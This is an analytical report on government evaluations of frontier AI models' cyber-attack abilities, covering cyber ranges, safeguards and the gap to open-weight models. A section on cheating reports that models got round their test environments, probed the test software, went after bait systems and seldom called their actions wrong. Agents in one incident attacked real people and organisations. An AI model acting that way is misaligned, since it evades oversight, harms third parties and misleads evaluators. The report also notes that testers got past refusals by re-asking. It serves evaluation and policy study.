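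In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network has about 20 machines, weak defences and a built-in route for the attacker.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range. gentic.news reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", the industrial range where the first version had got stuck, in 3 of 10.

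AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder test. AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and nobody planted a way in. The NCSC helped to review the design.

The range imitates the network of a research company, with separate sections for the office, management and research. Each agent started on an attacker's machine with no passwords for the company's systems. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the research section's administrator password, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The agents received no guidance beyond this goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. None of the institute's earlier ranges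 had produced this behaviour.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

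| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks | Success rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Spring | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 6–60% |
| Spring | The Last Ones | Later Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Spring | Cooling Tower | Later Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
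| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

### How much ten attempts can establish

The last column of the table allows for luck. Suppose a model has the same chance of success on every attempt, and it succeeds in a share *s* of *n* attempts. A standard estimate of the true rates that fit the result, called the Wilson interval, is

(*s* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/4*n*<sup>2</sup>)) ÷ (1 + *z*<sup>2</sup>/*n*),

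where *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95 per cent confidence. Three successes in ten fit any true rate from roughly 11 to 60 per cent, and six fit 31 to 83 per cent.

The two ranges overlap a great deal. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes would turn up about 26 per cent of the time, so the doubling from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence, since no earlier model had finished it.

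The scores are also too inconsistent to rank Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, gentic.news gives GPT-5.5 71.4 per cent, Mythos Preview 68.6 and GPT-5.4 52.4. But Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* gives a higher figure for Mythos Preview, from the institute's April report. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by about 4 points, more than the 2.8 points between it and GPT-5.5 in the gentic.news scores.

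But luck can't plausibly explain the Zero Energy results, in which one model failed every time and two newer ones never failed. The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out unfinished runs, so its true success rate would be lower if any of them ended because the model was stuck.

A jump from never finishing a test to always finishing it can still exaggerate how much a model has improved. On a 32-step attack with no chance to recover from mistakes, a model that gets each step right 96.3 per cent of the time finishes about 30 per cent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 98.4 per cent of the time finishes about 60 per cent. Such small gains in reliability can take a cyber range from unsolved to easy within a couple of model releases. For somebody defending a network, though, the finishing rate matters more than the reliability of each step.

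The institute also tracks progress by the length of task that models can complete on their own, measured in human working time. UK AISI says that this length has been doubling "every few months" in its narrow set of cyber tasks, and that the doubling has sped up. If the doubling time is *d* months, the length grows over a year by a factor of

2<sup>12/*d*</sup>.

Ability grows by a factor of 16 in a year if the doubling time *d* is three months, but only by a factor of 4 if it is six, so a little uncertainty about the doubling time creates much more in a forecast. The institute had human timings for few of its longest tasks, so its estimate supports the claim that ability is rising fast much better than it supports any prediction for late 2027.

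### Safeguards, defenders and a faulty router

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure ability, but a criminal with an ordinary account would be using the models with safeguards on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

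A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent offers less protection if people can keep trying. If each request independently has an 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, there is about a 59 per cent chance that at least one of ten will. But an attack on a whole network takes many requests, and OpenAI has filters and account monitoring that could stop it partway. The company also initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Ordinary customers therefore probably pose far less danger than somebody who has the same model without its protections.

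A bigger gap is that no security team watched Zero Energy's network, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion, although the machines had automated protection. The testers had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because the set did not work well on their simulated machines. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

An invented example shows how much a security team's response could change the results. Suppose the team has a 10 per cent chance each hour of noticing the intruder and throwing it out. An attack that takes *t* hours then has a 0.9<sup>*t*</sup> chance of finishing before that happens.

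| Run | Hours | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 | 1% |

Both models scored 100 per cent on the undefended range, but the faster one would be a much greater threat to this network. Speed hardly matters when nobody is monitoring the network, but it may decide whether an attack succeeds when a competent team is on duty. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor. The example assumes that the agent is equally easy to detect throughout, but an agent might work slowly to stay hidden, or carelessly set off alarms in the first minute.

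The models also had an easier start than the institute intended. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the range, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once inside a network than of whether it can get in from the internet. Breaking the hardened services was still an achievement. Companies misconfigure routers too, so the error is more a flaw in the experiment than a reason to feel safe.

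Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services, no employees and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations accumulate. A cloud provider might detect an attack that went unnoticed on this network, but an employee who reuses passwords might make the attack much easier. Nobody can tell from the range alone which difference matters more.

### Models that cheat

Some successes may not be successes at all. In July 2026 the institute reported on five models that it had put through 475 runs each, looking for actions that the rules banned or that fell outside the task. The models searched the web for answers, got round the limits of their test environment or probed the software running the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives these rates:

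| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

In less than half of cases, the models described their actions as wrong when the testers asked afterwards. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of a run rather than rely on the model's account of it.

Cheating can raise a model's score by no more than the share of runs in which it cheats. Suppose a model appears to solve 60 per cent of its tasks and cheats in 14.1 per cent of runs. In the worst case, every cheating run counted as a success and would otherwise have failed, so the score without cheating would be 45.9 per cent. An error of that size would make a close comparison between two models unreliable, but it couldn't make a model with weak hacking skills look like an expert.

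Cheating can also be evidence of danger. A model that breaks out of its environment to find an answer has failed the exercise, but it has shown a skill that criminals would pay for. In the incident of July 2026, AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Those runs don't show whether the agents could solve the task fairly, but they are worrying because the agents went outside the task to act against real targets.

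Newer models may cheat less in some situations. OpenAI gave its models exploit-writing tasks that were either the hardest in the set or impossible, and left other systems within reach as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56 per cent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in the UK institute's supply-chain simulations, which gave models different opportunities to cheat, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than earlier OpenAI models. A developer can train a model to stop cheating in one way without stopping it from cheating in others, so GPT-6 Astra's result on OpenAI's test doesn't remove the need to check runs on other tests.

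### Limits on computing

Other features of the tests, such as token limits, make models look less capable than they are. AISI limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, but a real attacker could pay for more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If the institute had applied the 50-million-token limit from its earlier study of computing power, it would have cut off at least half of those runs and might have concluded that the network was fairly secure.

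Zorz reports that the institute also thinks better software around the model, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve the results. The success rate on Zero Energy is already 100 per cent, so such improvements would show up as cheaper and faster attacks, or as success on harder tasks. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The two kinds of error affect different networks, so they don't cancel out. Generous budgets and human help would speed up an attack on an unwatched network, but such a network is already known to be vulnerable. The lack of defenders in the tests matters for organisations that have a security team, and for them the tests could greatly overstate the danger.

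### OpenAI's rating and real software

OpenAI's own tests used real software. Its policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity that a model reaches by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws and write working attacks for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention.
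- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it concluded that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to have done so. In the meantime, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

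The evidence includes GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that set, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a hardened browser, which only had to open a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

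The rating brought delays and restrictions on what customers could do, so OpenAI had reason not to exaggerate its model's powers for publicity. The UK institute also said that its results supported OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra meet the threshold. Zero Energy is only one network, and it bears mainly on the second condition. OpenAI's browser and operating-system results are better evidence for the first condition.

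Irregular, the security company that studied token budgets with the UK institute, was more cautious after testing GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, or 38 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
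|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict OpenAI, probably in part because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web content from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, the successful browser attack would have needed another flaw to escape. OpenAI's experts reported an attack that did get past the sandbox. They may also have drawn out more of the model's abilities than Irregular's tests did.

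The difficulty labels may also be unreliable, because GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. It still solved none of the elite challenges. The safest reading is that the model can break a good deal of widely used software but that some targets remain beyond it, at least within the limits of a test.

A range without defenders doesn't test whether a model can avoid detection, and in Irregular's shorter exercises GPT-6 Astra scored little better on this skill than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 per cent at evasion, against 51 for Sol. Its scores for attacking simulated networks and for finding and exploiting flaws both reached 100 per cent, up from Sol's 94 and 85 per cent respectively.

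### Attacks on record

For most of 2026, records of real attacks did not show the rise that would be expected if the tests had revealed a danger that was already present. In September, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Officials said much the same on 3 November.

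Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise to a group of agent programs written for legitimate security testing, which criminals and state-sponsored groups now use. The best known, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The NCSC's statement and the earlier one can both be true, because incident reports take time to arrive and AI-assisted attacks can replace older ones without raising the total.

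The attacks do not look much like Zero Energy. The NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses and produced a lot of detectable activity, and that following ordinary security advice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many ran on cheap open-weight models or on access bought from illegal resellers. But the search for weaknesses had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, so a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years could turn up in minutes.

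So the rise is real evidence of harm from AI, but poor evidence about the tests. A small hospital can conclude from it that its old security mistakes are more dangerous than they were last year, but a well-run bank can't use it to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra could get past its security team.

We can learn more about what the best models can do from the large number of software fixes. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. He said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Software becomes safer when defenders find these flaws, but every organisation then has more updates to install, and attackers can study each update to learn which flaws it fixes.

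### The cyber agencies' warnings

On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI would transform attack and defence. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies expected AI to shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said that the time defenders have to respond had fallen in some cases from days or weeks to hours.

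The forecast has held up reasonably well. Record numbers of fixes appeared over the summer, and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. But the advice that came with the forecast was familiar: to install updates promptly, limit what can be reached from the internet and separate important systems. The agency presumably still thought ordinary defences worked.

The NCSC was more specific in its annual review. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that the agency also thought it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure would use AI-powered malware by 2028. This forecast is milder than the headline of NCSC's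 *Cyber chief* (2026), which describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", because a single such attack would make the forecast true even if it did little damage.

The NCSC's annual review says that defenders will keep the structural advantage because they own their networks and can change them. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, had argued in September that AI would help attackers more for now. An automated system gets a clear signal of whether an attack has worked. It gets no such signal for a defensive change, which may also shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve the change. Both views can be right over different periods. The government's own trial of AI on its networks found hundreds of potential security issues, which supports the review's view only if somebody then fixes them.

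After Zero Energy, the NCSC called for action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency described the result as "a significant step up in cyber capability". This shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence, because the NCSC was reacting to a test whose design it had helped to review. Its reports of real incidents are independent of the institute's ranges and carry more weight here than its description of the result.

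### Tests and records that would settle it

The most useful experiment would repeat Zero Energy using the same model, both with and without a security team on duty. The institute could also repair the router, restore the missing Windows protections and record when the team first noticed the intruder. It could then have skilled human attackers try the same network. If they succeeded as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, the result would be as much evidence of the network's weakness as of the model's skill, and the model's advantage would be its $168 cost.

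The institute would need about 42 runs with defenders and 42 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent, so ten of each would be too few. At $168 per run, using the model would cost around $14,000. The defended runs would take about 650 hours at the median pace, and a security team would have to staff all of them. Staffing would cost more than the model, which may explain why such tests are rare.

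Separate runs with the safeguards on would show what an ordinary customer could achieve. Results from two OpenAI models can't show how widespread the ability is, but the institute expects to test models from other companies on its ranges.

Incident records could provide evidence about real attacks that simulations can't. A useful record would include which model the attacker used, how the attacker got access to it, whether the victim's software was up to date, and how long the intrusion went unnoticed. The NCSC could publish totals without naming victims, and AI companies could publish how many attacks they had blocked. The figures would have gaps because investigators often won't be able to identify the model.

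Even incomplete records of real attacks could show whether the cyber ranges are a good guide to them. If they are, successful intrusions should start to increase among organisations with current software and a security team on duty. If nearly all the new victims had left old weaknesses unfixed, the ranges have overstated the danger to everybody else.

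## Does protecting weights matter when open-weight models follow within months?

Many of the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026 used open-weight models or resold access, so the attackers had no need to steal weights. This weakens the case for institutes to put weight protection first. If open-weight models soon match the protected ones, protection only delays attackers' access to those capabilities, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

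Open-weight models now probably trail frontier models in hacking ability by four to seven months. Protecting weights therefore matters a good deal for the newest models, especially unreleased ones, but does little to prevent misuse once anyone can download an equally capable model.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually start from an open-weight model and look back to the first closed model that did as well:

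gap = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with at least the same score

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method to two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

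The institute gives the seven-month figure less weight because it has few cyber ranges. The results also don't show whether a model stalled on a range because one step was too hard or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

*How far behind are open models?* describes a bias that can make the gap between closed and open models look too long. When scores depend partly on luck, the first model to pass a threshold has often done better than it usually would. Testers tend to run more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass early by luck. The method also measures only past gaps, such as the 4.3 months before DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview. A network's defenders want to know how long they have before an open-weight model matches today's best closed one, which nobody can measure until it happens.

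Other estimates of the cyber gap are similar. Lyptus Research put it at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reached a slightly higher figure for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the developer of GLM-5.2.

The gap in general ability seems to be shorter. The research group Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. That lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December.

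| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

Open-weight models can fall further behind in ability even if their lag in months stays the same. If they are *g* months behind and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, they can complete tasks 2<sup>−*g*/*d*</sup> times as long as the best closed models can. Lyptus Research also estimates the doubling time at 5.7 months, about the same as the lag, which would mean open-weight models can complete tasks half as long. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, those tasks would be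 about a quarter as long.

### Two tests of Kimi

The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before the company published its weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering the flaw to running the attacker's commands on the target. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the leading American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

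On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if given initial access.

The July estimate of the gap left an important question open. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in the spring, and nobody knew whether open-weight models would repeat them as quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave an answer on 8 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three harder ranges as a closed model from June, and the institute judged that the gap had "broadly held". Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results for each range:

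| Range | What the attacker faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | Finished 3 of 10 | Finished 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no passwords; one vulnerable website, updated machines | Finished 1 of 10 | Never finished; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | Hardened network with no planted route | Finished 0 of 12 | Finished 0 of 12 |

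Neither model took over the well-secured network that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models had taken over. Twelve failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 24 per cent, calculated by the same method as the earlier ranges, so a patient attacker might still succeed. We also can't tell from the tests which model is stronger, since a difference of one success in ten could easily be luck.

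A successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, each success on Doing Life cost about $140, and the single success on Doing Life Advanced cost about $420. Even $420 would deter few criminals. But no security team was watching, as on the other ranges.

### Safeguards on a published model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring and can train away its refusals, as a thief could with stolen weights. The developer can publish a safer version later but can't make anyone switch to it.

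Attackers may have few safeguards to remove from open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused the UK institute's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, although the testers used it as Moonshot offered it to customers. They had to switch off the safeguards on Claude Mythos 5 to compare ability fairly. For a criminal with an ordinary account, the open-weight Kimi is therefore probably more useful than Mythos.

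Price also matters. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Removing hacking from the training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing the relevant material from its training data. The aim is to leave no hidden ability for a later owner to unlock, so this is one of the few protections that could survive the release of the weights.

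*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

It isn't surprising that removing material from post-training had only a small effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and removing material at that stage can't erase what Kimi K3 had already learned from its original training text. Much of the cybersecurity skill also overlaps with ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

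The more important question is how cheaply an attacker could restore the model's skill at writing exploits, which Moonshot had tried to reduce. Moonshot trained the model on hundreds of subjects, but an attacker would need to add only one. The company's figures don't cover this, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) points out that they come from a launch post, not a technical report. The UK institute's December tests don't cover it either, because they measured attacks on whole networks, not exploit writing.

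An institute could ask Moonshot for the unfiltered version of its model, train both versions on the same hacking tasks and compare how much computing power each needs to reach the same score. If the filtered version needs only a few hundred dollars' worth, filtering offers little protection. If it needs millions of dollars' worth, filtering would keep the skill from most criminals, though probably not from a state.

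Filtering also has a cost for defenders, who need to write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also narrow the gap by distillation, training its own model on the guarded model's answers without access to the weights. Suppose a company opens 200 accounts with Larkfield, the invented developer, and collects 5,000 answers through each. Larkfield would send out these million answers as ordinary sales. At 2,000 words each, they would take up about 12 gigabytes, just over 1 per cent of the size of the one-terabyte file that holds Lark's weights.

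Distillation has limits. The rival still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it, and the copy learns only from the answers the rival collected. If Larkfield's filter blocks questions about hacking, those answers will contain very little about hacking.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure but scored less than half as much as the leading American models on ExploitBench, which is consistent with distillation. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that Moonshot spent less effort on hacking than on other skills. Moonshot would have to disclose its training data to show which explanation is right.

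If the explanation is right, a filter on hacking questions stops some criminals directly and also keeps the skill out of copies. But the second benefit may not last long, because Moonshot found a way to supply whatever Kimi K3 had lacked. Three months after Kimi K3 appeared, Moonshot had a version that scored 90.5 per cent on its hacking test, before the company removed anything.

### What defenders can do with the time

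Supporters of guarding weights can accept all this and still think that giving defenders a few months of early access is worthwhile. The benefit depends on how quickly fixes are installed. Suppose, for example, that defenders publish fixes as soon as a new closed model appears, and the number of machines without them halves every *h* months. If an open-weight model catches up after *g* months, the share of machines still exposed is 0.5<sup>*g*/*h*</sup>.

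| Time for unpatched machines to halve | 4-month gap | 7-month gap | 10-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 56% |

A cloud company in the first row is nearly safe after four months, so a longer gap would hardly help it. A hospital in the last row remains exposed whether the gap is four months or ten. It would gain much more from patching fast enough to halve its unpatched machines every two months than from the longer gap. Protecting weights helps most in the middle row, where patching takes about as long as the gap itself. Real patching is less regular than this, and some machines never get updates.

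Fixes can also help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 analysed security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws being fixed and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). An attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website, but the finding means that a rush of new fixes makes organisations that are slow to install them less safe, at least until they do. The Five Eyes cyber agencies listed slow patching and outdated systems among the weaknesses that AI would exploit best, CyberScoop reports.

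### The dispute over open weights

Restricting Claude Mythos Preview probably gave defenders several months, though it couldn't have given them years. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Uren (2026) wrote in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, but this was premature, because the best open-weight model at the time was well behind Mythos Preview.

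Others argue that the danger was never as great as the restrictions implied. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls that the podcast host Rob Wiblin warned in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Some weeks before the article, Lambert had replied that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had changed. He thought that publishing Mythos itself would have sped up the existing trend without transforming it.

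He became less sure after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, and wrote that he still largely held his view but was "nervous about it". In November, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, though these relied on old weaknesses. The report partly supports both sides, but so far the attacks look more like Lambert's acceleration than Wiblin's disaster. It is weak evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for only a few weeks.

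Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers and search for weaknesses without sending patient data or details of its network to another company. The developer can't withdraw the model or change it halfway through the work. Aspen Digital reports evaluations by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 compared well with leading closed models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, and cost half as much. Researchers benefit too, because some safety research, including work by the UK institute's Model Transparency team, requires direct access to the weights.

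These benefits are a good reason not to ban open-weight models in general, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable model on the day it is finished. Defenders can do much of this work with a six-month-old model, while attackers gain most from abilities that defenders haven't had time to prepare for.

Some of RAND's experts also doubted that weights can be protected from a determined state. If they are right, protecting weights mainly delays criminals and less capable states. That delay is still worth having, because most hospitals are more likely to be attacked by a ransomware gang than by a leading intelligence service. But it would be a mistake for national defence plans to assume that rival governments are half a year behind.

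The published gaps also understate the head start a thief could gain. They are measured from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose Larkfield finishes Lark three months before releasing it, and an open-weight rival matches it five months after the release. Somebody who steals the weights the day Lark is finished has its capabilities eight months before an open-weight model offers them. Larkfield should therefore concentrate its strictest security on unreleased models, and could relax it, as far as misuse is concerned, once an open-weight model has caught up.

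### Dating the next catch-up

Tests on the Zero Energy network could show whether the gap between closed and open-weight models is widening or closing. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. If the gap is still four to seven months, an open-weight model should take over the network between January and April 2027. According to Faisal, the UK institute expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models sometime in 2027. The comparison would be fair only if the institute kept the same network, token limit and number of attempts, and checked that developers hadn't trained their models on descriptions of the network.

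The value of the months before open-weight models catch up depends on how quickly systems are patched, which governments could measure relatively easily. For each serious flaw that a restricted model finds, they would need to know what share of affected machines had the fix after one, four and seven months, with separate figures for hospitals, utilities and small firms. If most hospital machines were still exposed after seven months, paying engineers to update or replace them would probably protect patients better than tightening security around a developer's model weights.

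## Can government institutes do this work safely and with authority?

Besides choosing the right subjects, an institute needs companies to give it their models, has to contain those models during tests, and must produce results that add to what the cyber agencies already know. In 2026 the UK institute had trouble with containment and access. In July, agents in one of its tests attacked strangers on the internet, and in September the White House asked American companies to stop sending it new models.

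The institute has recovered from both. But its access still depends on people in California and Washington, and no outside reviewer seems to have confirmed that its test environment is now safe.

### Access by agreement

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only new legislation could give it one. It relies on agreements instead. The British government has signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and AISI reports that all three include commitments to work with it. The institute also made a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Such documents usually record intentions, so a company that changes its mind can stop sending models.

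Developers can give government institutes deep access to their systems voluntarily. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2025, allowing both the British and American bodies to test their safeguards. A regulator with a legal right to one standard copy of a model might learn less than invited testers who can switch off the filters and ask the engineers how those filters work.

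The bigger weakness is that the institute cannot block a release, even when its testers find something dangerous. Suppose they discover that Lark can take over hospital networks, and Larkfield plans to release it on Friday. The institute can ask Larkfield to wait or to strengthen the filter. It can also publish its findings and warn its national security partners and other governments, which the UK government lists among the regular recipients of those findings. If Larkfield goes ahead anyway, the institute has no other options. It said at its founding that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and Parliament could not pass a law in time.

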